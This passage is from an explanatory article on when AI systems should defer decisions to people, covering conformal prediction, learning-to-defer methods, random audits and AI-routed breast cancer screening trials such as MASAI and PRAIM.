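3. Choose a tolerable failure rate *ε*, sort the *N* scores from low to high, and take the one in position ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*)⌉, rounding up. With 400 cases and *ε* = 15%, this is the 341st. Call its value *q*.
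4. In a new case, keep every option whose probability is at least 1 − *q*.
5. If exactly one option remains, carry it out. Otherwise, ask a person to choose.

Suppose *q* is 0.7, so options with a probability of 0.3 or more stay in the set. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.35, both stay and the robot asks which one. If it gives the plastic bowl 0.8, only that option stays and the robot goes ahead.

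Step 3 works if the new case comes from the same source as the 400 old ones, because its score is then equally likely to land in any of 401 places in the ranking. The right answer stays in the set whenever the score is among the lowest 341, and 341/401 is just over 85%. This holds even if the model's probabilities are wrong, but a worse model produces larger sets and more requests for help. When Ren and colleagues replaced their usual model, PaLM-2L, with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options late in the list, plans succeeded just as often but the share of cases needing help rose from 67% to 86%.

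For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrated on whole sequences, scoring each by the lowest probability that the model gave to any correct step. This avoids having to combine separate confidences for each step. However, in a test of sorting toy food with a target of 75%, the robot still asked for help at some point in 92% of trials.

Conformal prediction's guarantee applies only on average over all cases. A robot with an 85% success target could be right 95% of the time on the easier 80% of its tasks and 45% of the time on the rest. The guarantee also doesn't limit the error rate to 15% among the cases that the robot handles alone. If the robot asks for help in 67% of cases and every failure falls in the other 33%, it could be confident but wrong in as many as 45% of its unsupervised actions without breaking the guarantee.

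That limit depends on the old and new cases being exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their probabilities. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025) state this as their main assumption in *No Need for "Learning" to Defer?*, which applies the same rule to image classifiers, accepting a set with one label and sending everything else to a person. The assumption may fail if a household buys glass bowls or a software update replaces the language model. The robot would keep using the old *q*, and its failure rate could rise without any increase in requests for help. The operator would have to collect and label new cases, which took Ren and colleagues between 1.5 and 4 hours for each set of 400.

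KnowNo's guarantee also holds only if the person answers truthfully, the text given to the model describes the scene correctly, and the robot can physically do what it plans. The last condition sometimes failed in a real kitchen. With a target of 85%, the planner chose correctly in 87% of trials, compared with 62% without help, but the robot completed the task in only 76%.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

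A 15% failure rate may be acceptable for sorting toys, but not where a single failure is catastrophic. Even small risks add up over time. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of completing a thousand steps without a failure. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) asked what an agent can guarantee in this situation if it may consult a mentor.

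At each step *t* the agent sees a situation *x<sub>t</sub>* and either chooses an action *y<sub>t</sub>* or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. Let *μ<sub>t</sub>*(*x<sub>t</sub>*, *y<sub>t</sub>*) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The chance of surviving all *T* steps is the product of these, and the agent's loss is its shortfall against the mentor, whose policy is *π*:

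*R<sub>T</sub>* = ∏ *μ<sub>t</sub>*(*x<sub>t</sub>*, *π*(*x<sub>t</sub>*)) − ∏ *μ<sub>t</sub>*(*x<sub>t</sub>*, *y<sub>t</sub>*).

The agent never observes *μ*, because in practice one can see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. It learns about safety only from the mentor. Plaut and colleagues want both the total loss and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question to approach zero as *T* grows.

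The first result is that, without further assumptions, any agent whose rate of questions falls to zero has a worst-case loss that approaches 1, so in that case it almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own safe action, so asking about one section doesn't help the agent in the others. The number of sections grows faster than the number of questions, so the agent has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess adds a little risk, and there are enough of them to make a catastrophe nearly certain.

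The positive result needs the mentor's policy to be reasonably simple. Roughly, it must belong to a known class of policies that an agent could learn by ordinary trial and error if mistakes were harmless. The agent then does two things. It asks at random with a small fixed probability and uses the answers to learn which policy the mentor follows. It also asks whenever the present situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take. The random questions keep the number of mistakes low, and the questions about unfamiliar situations keep each mistake cheap. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds are

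loss ≤ *T*<sup>−1/(2*n*+1)</sup> and questions per step ≤ *T*<sup>−1/(4*n*+2)</sup>,

where *n* is the number of features that describe a situation.

Both go to zero, but the second can do so extremely slowly. With one feature, halving the bound on the question rate takes 64 times as many steps. With ten features, it takes 2<sup>42</sup> (over four trillion) times as many. The theorem shows that an agent can safely become self-sufficient, but it gives little reason to expect this within the working life of a real system.

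The mentor in this model always answers and follows a fixed policy, which may be imperfect. Because the agent's loss is measured relative to that policy, an agent with a careless mentor may end up about as careless. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that lack a mentor who is almost always safe.

The assumption about similarity, which they call local generalization, is that advice from one situation carries over to nearby ones:

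|*μ<sub>t</sub>*(*x*, *π*(*x*)) − *μ<sub>t</sub>*(*x*, *π*(*x*′))| ≤ *L* · ‖*x* − *x*′‖.

Using advice from situation *x*′ in situation *x* may reduce safety, but by at most *L* times the distance between them, where *L* is a constant the agent need not know. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a spot on an X-ray. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, a good description of the situation has to place the two far apart. The agent doesn't have to build that description, but it needs a reliable way to detect unfamiliar situations. This is hard for software agents, because the command that clears a test database may differ by one word from the command that clears the live one.

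Avoiding catastrophe is easy for an agent that does nothing, so the later paper also requires the agent to earn rewards, which the first did not. The agent acts in a world where some actions permanently close off others and nobody resets the agent. Plaut and colleagues prove that its average shortfall per step and its rate of questions can still both go to zero. This guarantee is weaker than the earlier one on safety alone, in which the total loss goes to zero.

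### Auditing the cases that nobody flagged

Plaut and colleagues' agent asks some of its questions at random because it can't learn the mentor's policy from unfamiliar situations alone. An operator needs random checks for a related reason. Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases a week and flags 1,000 of them, in which reviewers find 300 errors. The operator still doesn't know how many errors are in the other 9,000. The operator can't assume the same 30% error rate there, because the system flagged the 1,000 cases for being doubtful. Chow's method of working out errors from the rejection rate doesn't help either, because it needs correct probabilities and the system's may be wrong.

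A random audit fills the gap. The operator draws *n* of the unflagged cases by lot and has a person check them. If a share *p̂* turn out to be wrong, the true rate lies, with about 95% confidence, within

*p̂* ± 1.96 √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*).

Suppose the operator audits 400 cases and finds 12 errors. The estimated error rate is 3%, give or take 1.7 points, or between 120 and 420 errors among the 9,000. The best guess is 270, so the system flags only a little over half of all errors. Halving the margin requires auditing four times as many cases. If 1,600 audited cases had the same share of errors, the range would narrow to between 195 and 345.

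Small audits that find no errors are easy to overrate. Sánchez had a person recheck 25 answers that the automatic grader had passed, and the person found no mistakes. Sánchez points out that the true error rate could still be up to about 13%. At that rate, about one in every 32 samples of 25 answers would contain no mistakes. It takes about 300 clean cases to rule out an error rate above 1% with 95% confidence, and about 3,000 to rule out one above 0.1%. Audits are therefore a good way to find common errors but can easily miss rare disasters, and limits on what the system can do are a more dependable protection against those.

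The cost threshold would reject most audit requests because it is based only on how an answer helps the case at hand. But an audit answer improves the threshold itself, which affects thousands of later cases. Audit cases also have to be drawn at random. If reviewers choose cases that look odd to them, the sample again consists of doubtful cases.

### Learning where to spend a fixed number of checks

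An operator with many kinds of task must also decide how to divide the audits among them. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) studies this problem for a company that wants an accurate average for each task, such as the mean answer to each survey question. AI predictions are cheap, but the company can afford only a fixed number of human labels.

The method uses the human labels to correct the AI's estimate. Suppose an AI scores 10,000 customer reviews and the average is 4.0. People also score a random 100 of them, and on those the AI's average is 4.1 and the human average is 3.7. The AI is 0.4 too high on this sample, so the corrected average for all the reviews is 3.6. In general, the method multiplies the AI's predictions by a coefficient *λ* between 0 and 1, so it relies on them less where they track human answers poorly.

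How many labels a task needs depends on the variation in human answers that remains after this correction, which Ye and colleagues call its rectification difficulty *A*. An AI that is always exactly 0.4 too high is easy to correct, while one that is sometimes far too high and sometimes far too low is not. If the difficulties were known, the best plan would give each task labels in proportion to

√(*wA*/*c*),

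where *w* is the task's importance and *c* the cost of a label. In the survey that Ye and colleagues used, difficulty ranged from 0.024 to 0.239 across 68 questions. With equal importance and cost, the hardest question should therefore get about three times as many labels as the easiest.

Nobody knows the difficulties in advance, and a separate pilot study would use up part of the budget. Ye and colleagues propose a method, TRD-UCB, that learns the difficulties during labeling by updating its estimates of *λ* and *A* for a task after each label. It then requests the next label for the task where one more could plausibly reduce the error most for its cost, using optimistic estimates for tasks with few labels so far. A task that looks easy after three labels will get more until there is good evidence that it is easy.

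In a simulation with 2,000 labels, TRD-UCB's expected error was 3.4% higher than that of an ideal plan based on the true difficulty of every task, compared with 36.4% higher for an equal split. It could therefore match the accuracy of an equal split with up to 22.7% fewer labels. On the real survey, which had over 2,000 respondents, the saving was at most 4.5%. Savings are largest when tasks differ widely in difficulty, importance and cost, so a team whose tasks are very similar may as well divide its audits evenly.

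TRD-UCB measures how reliable the AI is on each kind of task, but it does not identify which individual outputs are wrong. It also requires the labelled cases to come from the same population as the rest. If people had scored only the reviews that were difficult for the AI, the correction of 0.4 would reflect only those reviews, and applying it to all 10,000 could make the average less accurate.

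## Sending each case to whoever is likelier to be right

Chow's rule and the threshold rule compare the machine's chance of error with a penalty for asking a person. Neither accounts for how likely the person is to decide that particular case correctly. This matters a great deal under deferral, because the person decides the whole case in place of the machine.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a program that looks for melanoma and can pass a patient to a doctor. The program is bad at recognising melanomas that have no pigment. A rule based on doubt would pass all of these on, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the program should answer. There may also be illnesses that the doctor knows so well that the program should pass them on even when it is fairly confident. With invented numbers, the two cases look like this:

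| | Program right | Doctor right | Rule based on doubt (defer below 80%) | Rule based on comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma without pigment | 60% | 50% | Doctor decides | Program decides |
| Illness the doctor knows well | 90% | 97% | Program decides | Doctor decides |

If the two kinds are equally common, the rule based on doubt is right 70% of the time and the comparison 78.5%. Both make the same number of requests.

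### The optimal rule

Let *η<sub>k</sub>*(*x*) be the probability that label *k* is the true one for case *x*. The machine does best to answer with the most probable label. Let *m* be the person's answer, *y* the true label and *c*(*x*) the cost of asking, on a scale where an error costs 1. The system should defer when

P(*m* = *y* | *x*) − *c*(*x*) > max<sub>*k*</sub> *η<sub>k</sub>*(*x*).

The program should defer to the person when the person's chance of being right on this case, minus the penalty for asking, is higher than the program's. In the second row of the table, the doctor's chance is 0.07 higher, so the program should defer if the penalty is 0.05 but not if it is 0.1.

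The comparison reduces to Chow's rule, which uses a fixed threshold, when the person is equally accurate on every kind of case. If the person is always 95% likely to be right and asking counts as 0.05 of an error, the machine should answer whenever its own chance of being right is at least 90%. Madras and colleagues prove that the two rules are equivalent for any decision-maker whose loss is constant. A team whose reviewers are about equally good at everything therefore gains little from comparing the machine with the reviewer on each case.

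The left-hand side averages over whatever the person may know that the machine does not. A radiologist with the patient's records can be right more often than the best possible program that has only the X-ray. The program can still route cases well without the records if it has evidence of how often the radiologist was right on similar images.

As written, the rule also treats every error as equally bad. Where a missed fraud costs more than a false alarm, the system should compare the expected costs of errors instead. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) does this, and finds that its advantage over random assignment varies greatly with the costs and the experts.

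### Learning the rule from data

Nobody knows these probabilities, so the system has to learn them from past cases that record the true label and the person's answer. Madras and colleagues called this learning to defer. Their training loss counts the machine's loss on each case it answers and the person's loss on each case it defers to the person, and training adjusts both how the machine answers and when it defers.

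They tried it on records of criminal defendants, where the task was to predict who would reoffend. The decision-maker was a second program with one extra fact about each defendant. To make it inconsistent, they flipped its answers for younger defendants 30% of the time, which left it less accurate overall than the first program. The system learned to defer more on older defendants and less on younger ones, and at its best it beat either program alone.

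Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found a flaw in this method when they tried their own version of its loss on photographs. Their model learned never to defer, because the classifier's loss on its training images fell towards zero while the expert's stayed the same. Answering therefore always appeared to give a lower loss than deferring.

The goal is to minimise the number of errors, but that number is a poor training signal. A tiny change usually leaves it the same, so it doesn't indicate how to adjust the program. Programmers instead use a surrogate loss, a smooth function that is easier to minimise and ideally leads to the same decisions.

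Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "defer" as one more label, written ⊥. The network gives a score *g<sub>k</sub>* to every ordinary label and a score *g*<sub>⊥</sub> to deferring, and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

*s<sub>k</sub>* = exp(*g<sub>k</sub>*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*g<sub>j</sub>*), where the sum includes ⊥.

The loss on one training case is

*L* = −log *s<sub>y</sub>* − **1**[*m* = *y*] · log *s*<sub>⊥</sub>.

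The first term is the usual loss for a classifier, and is large when the true label has a small share. The second is large when deferring has a small share, but it counts only when the person was right, because the factor **1**[*m* = *y*] is 1 in those cases and 0 in the rest. In the rest, training only pushes the network towards the true label. In use, the network defers if ⊥ has the highest score and otherwise answers with the highest-scoring label.

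A surrogate is consistent if minimising it, with unlimited data and no restriction on the functions the network can learn, gives exactly the optimal rule. A small case shows why this one is. Suppose that on a certain kind of image the true label is "cat" 70% of the time and "dog" 30%, and the person is right 90% of the time. The average loss is

−0.7 log *s*<sub>cat</sub> − 0.3 log *s*<sub>dog</sub> − 0.9 log *s*<sub>⊥</sub>.

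The shares that minimise it are proportional to the weights 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. Dividing by their sum, 1.9, gives 0.37 for cat, 0.16 for dog and 0.47 for deferring, so the network defers. If the person were right only 60% of the time, the shares would be 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38, and the network would answer "cat". Because all the shares have the same denominator, comparing them is the same as comparing the machine's chance of being right with the person's.

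Consistency guarantees less for real networks, which have limited data and can't learn every function. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) shows that even for simple classifiers, which separate cases with a flat boundary, learning to defer properly is computationally hard and the earlier surrogate losses fail. It offers an exact but slower algorithm and a new surrogate loss. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) adds that the earlier losses can miss a perfect combination of classifier and deferral rule even when one exists within the family of models being trained.

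### Why train the two parts together

A simpler approach is to train the most accurate classifier possible and then fit a deferral rule to it. This can waste the classifier's capacity on cases the person would have handled anyway.

Suppose an office receives 100 letters a day, 60 in English and 40 in Welsh, and has to sort complaints from enquiries. Its clerk sorts 95% of the English letters and 60% of the Welsh ones correctly. Its sorting program is so small that it can learn only one language.

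| | English letters right | Welsh letters right | All letters right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that learns English | 85% | 50% | 71 |
| Program that learns Welsh | 50% | 95% | 68 |

Trained alone, the program learns English, because that gets more letters right. The clerk is still better at both languages, so the deferral rule sends the clerk all 100 letters, and the clerk gets 57 + 24 = 81 right. If the office trains both parts together, the program learns Welsh, which makes it less accurate on its own, and the clerk reads only the English letters. Together they get 57 + 38 = 95 right, with 60 requests to the clerk instead of 100.

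Mozannar and Sontag simulated a similar situation in 200 trials, with two groups of cases and an expert who was good at one of them. Joint training was on average 6.4 points more accurate than comparing the confidence of two separately trained models. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, joint training reached 70% accuracy with 2,000 training images, while the separate models reached 62%. With the full training set, the advantage was only about one point.

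This fits the theory. Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, bound the worst-case gap between joint and separate training by using the VC dimension, a measure of how rich a family of models is. If the classifier's family has dimension *d<sub>h</sub>* and the deferral rule's has *d<sub>r</sub>*, the gap for the best-chosen families lies between

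1/(*d<sub>h</sub>* + 1) and *d<sub>r</sub>*/*d<sub>h</sub>*.

With *d<sub>h</sub>* = 1,000 and *d<sub>r</sub>* = 10, that is between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. A program with enough capacity to learn both languages has less need to know which one the clerk reads, though it may still need to send the clerk some cases. Separate training can even work better if the person has answered few of the training cases, because the classifier can still learn from the rest. So joint training is mainly useful when the model is small or data is scarce. A team that builds on a large pretrained model can probably leave the model unchanged and fit only the deferral rule.

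Neither approach guarantees that the combined system treats people fairly. Mozannar and Sontag's classifier wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English at a rate 23 percentage points higher than other tweets. For one simulated annotator, the gap was 3 points. When the system compared the two models' confidence to decide when to defer, the gap grew to 45 points. Anyone who cares about such gaps therefore has to measure them on the whole system.

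### Several experts and missing answers

With several experts, the system compares the machine with the expert most likely to be right on the case. In *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2022) extended the surrogate by giving each expert its own "defer" label and second term, and proved that the extended surrogate is consistent.

Adding experts can nevertheless make the trained system worse. In the cat and dog example, one expert who is right 90% of the time leaves shares of 0.37 and 0.16 for the two animals. Ten such experts bring the sum of the weights to 10 and the shares down to 0.07 and 0.03. The order is still correct, but the difference is so small that a network with limited data can easily get the order wrong. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, showed this on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, by adding simulated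 experts who each knew five kinds of dog. The accuracy of the whole system fell even though each new expert added knowledge. For each training case, their remedy keeps only one expert term, the one for the expert with the highest current score among those who answered correctly. They prove that this version is also consistent.

Collecting training data is a bigger practical obstacle. The standard methods need every expert's answer on every training case. For eight experts and 50,000 images, that means 400,000 answers, most of them on images that already have a label. Mozannar and Sontag partly solved this problem for one expert. They trained a model on 5,000 images to predict when the expert would be wrong, then used its predictions in place of the expert's answers on the other 50,000.

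Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025), in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, build the filling-in into the training itself. They use expectation–maximisation, a standard method for data with gaps, which alternates between estimating the missing parts and refitting the models:

1. Give each expert a model that predicts their answers, and fit it to the answers they did give.
2. Use these models to estimate the missing answers as probabilities. With the true label, also estimate which expert, or the classifier, should have had each case.
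3. Change these assignments as little as possible until everyone's average share of the work falls within limits that the designer has set.
4. Refit the expert models, the classifier and the router to the completed data, and return to step 2.

Nguyen and colleagues randomly removed answers from several datasets and scored each method by its average accuracy over every way of dividing the cases between people and the classifier, from people deciding all of them to the classifier deciding all of them.

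| Dataset | Experts | Score with all answers | Best rival, 70% missing | Nguyen and colleagues, 70% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2, simulated | 75.4 | 67.7 | 71.2 |
| Chaoyang (tissue samples) | 2, real | 89.5 | 87.1 | 88.4 |
| MiceBone (microscope images) | 8, real | 79.6 | 82.6 | 83.1 |

With 70% of the answers missing, the method scored about 4 points lower on the first dataset and 1 point lower on the second. On MiceBone, however, every method did better with answers missing. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to experts whose accuracy differed between the training and test images. With complete answers, the system favoured the expert who had done best on the training images, and that expert did less well on the test images.

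The workload limits in step 3 keep the best expert from getting most of the cases. On Chaoyang, with three experts and the classifier taking about a quarter of the images, the system without limits sent 46% of the images to the expert who was right 99% of the time, and it reached 97.4% accuracy. Giving the experts equal shares lowered accuracy to 96.4%. Nguyen and colleagues consider such a loss small, but it means about 40% more errors. Their better argument is that the best expert may become less accurate with the extra work. They cite a radiologist who misdiagnosed a patient on a day with 162 cases, when the average was 50. The limits apply to average shares, so they don't stop a queue from building up on a busy afternoon.

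### Choosing an expert without training

Bary and colleagues do not train a deferral rule. Their conformal method produces a set of possible labels for each case and asks a person unless the set contains exactly one. It chooses which person to ask using a score called segregativity, which measures how well an expert tells apart the labels in the set.

Suppose the set is {cat, dog}. For each expert, the method takes the past cases where both the expert's answer and the true label were cat or dog, and calculates the share the expert got right. It sends the image to an expert with 90% accuracy overall but 97% on cats and dogs before one with 96% overall but 92% on cats and dogs. If an expert joins or leaves, the operator only has to add or remove their record.

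The tests used answers from real people. In CIFAR10-H, 2,571 people each labelled 200 photographs and were right 95% of the time on average. Combining people with a network that was right 92.4% of the time alone gave 99.57% accuracy, compared with 98.95% for always using the most accurate person available for each image. On ImageNet16-H, with 145 people and a network that was right 99.14% of the time alone, the combination reached 99.40%.

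These results come from the setting with the highest accuracy, which on CIFAR10-H sent 63% of the images to people. The method asked each person it used up to 11 times fewer questions than the rule of always asking the most accurate person, but mostly because it spread the questions over more people. It fell below the best-person benchmark when it had roughly 15 or fewer past answers per label from each expert.

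The method compares experts to choose whom to ask, but it still decides whether to ask based on the program's uncertainty. If an image of a melanoma without pigment left two labels in the set, it would go to the best available doctor, even if that doctor was worse than the program. The segregativity score also ignores differences within a label. If an annotator misjudges hate speech only in one dialect, a trained deferral rule could learn that from the text, but segregativity averages the annotator's performance across dialects.

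### Experts who change

A deferral rule is learned from how particular people performed when they supplied its training data. Bary and colleagues object that the system must be retrained when a new colleague joins or someone's skill changes, with 700 to 179,200 labelled examples in the studies they reviewed. In *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil (2026) also lists the fixed pool of experts as an open problem in the field, because experts such as doctors are available only at certain times.

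One reply is to let the rule depend on time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) replaces the person's chance of being right on case *x* with the chance at step *t* of a session, and gives the network the person's recent results. In tests on CIFAR-10, with experts whose accuracy followed the curves of three real annotators, the system scored 0.9 to 3.5 points higher than one that ignored time.

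Almost all of the gain came from what the network had learned in training about how a session typically goes. Withholding every recent result reduced the gain by at most 0.4 points. Recent results mattered more when the expert didn't follow the usual pattern, but even when performance dropped suddenly, they added no more than about 0.6 points. A team could therefore get much of the benefit from knowing that a certain annotator gets worse after the thirtieth image.

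The system learns how well a person is performing only from the cases it sends them. If it stops deferring to someone who is tired, it can't detect when they recover. Mou and colleagues suggest sending an occasional case to check on them, for much the same reason that an operator audits unflagged cases at random.

### Simulated people and skewed queues

Most of the experts in this literature are programs or simulations rather than people. Madras and colleagues used a second program as the expert, and Liu and colleagues' experts on dogs were rules with set accuracies. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) reports that as few as 20 past decisions can be enough to model a new expert, but its ten experts are synthetic. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) simulates the fatigue that its method adapts to. For chest X-rays, Mou and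 colleagues took a fatigue curve from a study of radiologists and amplified it to make the differences between methods clear.

Simulation does let researchers check whether a method finds the right rule, because they already know the rule. Some evidence also comes from real answers, including Bary and colleagues' results and part of Nguyen and colleagues'. Mou and colleagues replayed their three annotators' answers in the original order and found gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, close to the simulated gains, although 200 answers were too few to establish the smallest gain. But all of these people answered before any system was choosing cases for them. Hospitals have since run live trials in breast cancer screening.

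Recorded answers may be misleading if a person's accuracy on one case depends on which other cases they get, because deferral changes which cases they see. Harder deferred cases are not enough to cause this problem, since the optimal rule already uses the person's accuracy on each case.

Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found that people can become less accurate when most of the cases sent to them belong to one class. They had 226 people recruited online sort 150 galaxy images passed on by a deferral method into smooth and not smooth. People correctly identified 72% of the smooth galaxies when the two classes were evenly mixed, but 62% when 90% of the images were smooth. Accuracy on the galaxies that were not smooth also fell when those dominated. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after a long run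 of identical answers. In the skewed queues, the longer the run before someone switched answers, the more likely the switch was to be wrong.

A difference of 10 points can reverse a deferral decision. If the program is right on 66% of certain smooth galaxies, a rule fitted to the even mix sends them to a person. The person then sees so many similar images that they do worse than the program would have.

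It is less clear how often real queues are this skewed. Pesenti and colleagues produced queues in which about 90% of the cases belonged to one class by removing much of that class from the training data. They also used a set of chest X-rays that was already unbalanced, with the rarer class making up 3.2% of the training images. When the program deferred a tenth of all cases, it deferred between 38% and 48% of the rare ones. If the rare class was equally rare among the test images, it made up 12% to 15% of the queue, so the person saw a more even mix than in the full set. The participants were also amateurs who got no feedback, and a radiologist who knows how rare a condition is may not be swayed by a long run of healthy patients.

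Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that the mix may be uneven, but they have not yet tested this. An operator can also measure people's accuracy on the cases they actually receive and refit the rule using the results. The new rule will again change which cases people receive, so one round of measurement may not be enough.

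## Trials of routing in breast cancer screening

Breast cancer screening has produced large-scale evidence of how people perform once a system starts choosing their cases, which recorded answers cannot show. This evidence can be checked against the later diagnoses of the women screened. Screening programmes regularly invite healthy women for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Radiologists find cancer in only five or six of every thousand women, so nearly all the images they read are normal.

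European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram. If a case is doubtful, a consensus meeting decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per thousand women than single reading, or one extra cancer in about 2,300 examinations. Many countries are short of breast radiologists, but this routing policy requests a second reading of every mammogram, however unlikely it is to change the outcome.

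### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested reserving the second reading for high-risk examinations. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to either ordinary double reading or screening supported by the AI system Transpara. The system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The scale was meant to put about a tenth of examinations at each score, but 7.2% scored 10.

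The system also helped the radiologists read the examinations. They could see the risk score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they could also turn on marks around suspicious spots, but only after looking at the images without them. If an examination was among the riskiest 1%, they were instructed to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the results at screening. The final report, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), added data on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening and before the next one is due.

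| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The routing rule accounts for nearly all of the 44% fall in the number of readings. One reading per woman, a second for each of the 3,800 examinations with a score of 10, and two for each of the 2,023 consensus meetings add up to 60,889 readings, close to the actual total. Working hours may fall by less than 44% if the remaining readings take longer.

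Interval cancers were the trial's main outcome, because they include the cancers that screening missed. Gommers and colleagues found 1.55 per thousand women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial ruled out an increase of more than 20%, as it was designed to do, but did not establish a decrease. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer interval cancers, which is correct as a count, but a difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance.

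AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Because randomisation should give both groups about the same number of cancers at the start, the other 65 must reflect some mixture of chance, cancers that double reading would have found at a later screening, and cancers that would never have caused trouble. Finding the last kind is overdiagnosis, which harms the patient, yet the figure of 80.5% includes all of these as successes. The types of cancer are fairly reassuring, since 53 of the 76 were invasive, mostly small, and there was no increase in the least aggressive kind of non-invasive growth. The next screening round should give better evidence, because earlier detection should leave fewer advanced cancers to find.

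Sixteen radiologists at one unit read all the mammograms, and the trial used one make of mammography machine and one AI system. Swedish radiologists recall few women by international standards, so the effect on false positives might be different in a programme that recalls many more.

### PRAIM: labels and alerts

A German study called PRAIM followed a different system, Vara, at 12 screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. Every examination still had two readers. The software labelled 56.7% of examinations "normal" in the worklist, classed about 1.5% as highly suspicious, and left the remaining 40% or so unclassified. It showed an alert for a highly suspicious examination only after a radiologist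 had judged the images harmless. The alert marked the suspicious region and prompted the radiologist to look again.

In the AI group of 260,739 women, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their minds after 1,077 of them. These changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or one cancer for every 11 alerts. That is an excellent yield, even if the second radiologist would have found some of these cancers anyway. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected alerts were also correct.

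Eisemann and colleagues estimate that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per thousand women with the system and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Radiologists also recalled slightly fewer women with the system, 37.4 per thousand compared with 38.3 without it.

These estimates need more caution than MASAI's because nobody assigned the examinations at random. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each one, and they could see the "normal" label before choosing. Some read the "normal" examinations in the AI viewer and switched to their old software for the rest, partly because it had a better zoom. That moved cancers into the comparison group. The raw rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per thousand, a difference of about 8%, so more than half of the reported increase comes from a statistical correction for who read each examination and how the AI had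 labelled it. Eisemann and colleagues tested the correction on a sham comparison that should have shown no effect, and it showed almost none (0.8%). The correction is probably sound, but it is less reliable than randomisation.

Non-invasive cancers accounted for 0.6 of the one extra cancer found per thousand, so overdiagnosis is a more serious worry here than in MASAI. The study has no figures on interval cancers yet, and at least one of its authors works for the company that makes Vara.

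### Routing a case and advising its reader

Both systems combine routing, which determines who reads a case, with advice, which changes what the reader knows while reading it. A designer can choose each separately. In MASAI, the rule on second readings is routing, and the visible scores and marks are advice. PRAIM did not change the number of readers, so its labels and alerts are advice, although the labels also influenced which software some radiologists used.

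The effects of the different parts of MASAI can be roughly separated. The routing rule saved work by giving some examinations fewer readers than in ordinary screening. It never added readers, so the extra cancers probably came from a change in how the radiologists read. Hernström and colleagues had intended such a change. They showed the scores so that readers would be slower to recall women with low scores and more watchful with high ones. The trial also put the high-risk examinations in a separate worklist, which may itself affect how radiologists read. A drawback of the routing rule is that a tenth or more of the detectable cancers would get only one reader, since 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening in earlier studies with the same software had a score of 10.

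An earlier Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to testing routing without advice. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the study's radiologists did their first readings without seeing the AI's result, and a high enough AI score sent an examination to the consensus meeting even if they had judged it normal. Eisemann and colleagues report that one radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists in that study, with 4% fewer recalls. In MASAI, the increase in cancers found was 29%. The two studies used different software, so the comparison is loose, but it is consistent with the idea that much of MASAI's increase came from the AI's advice to radiologists.

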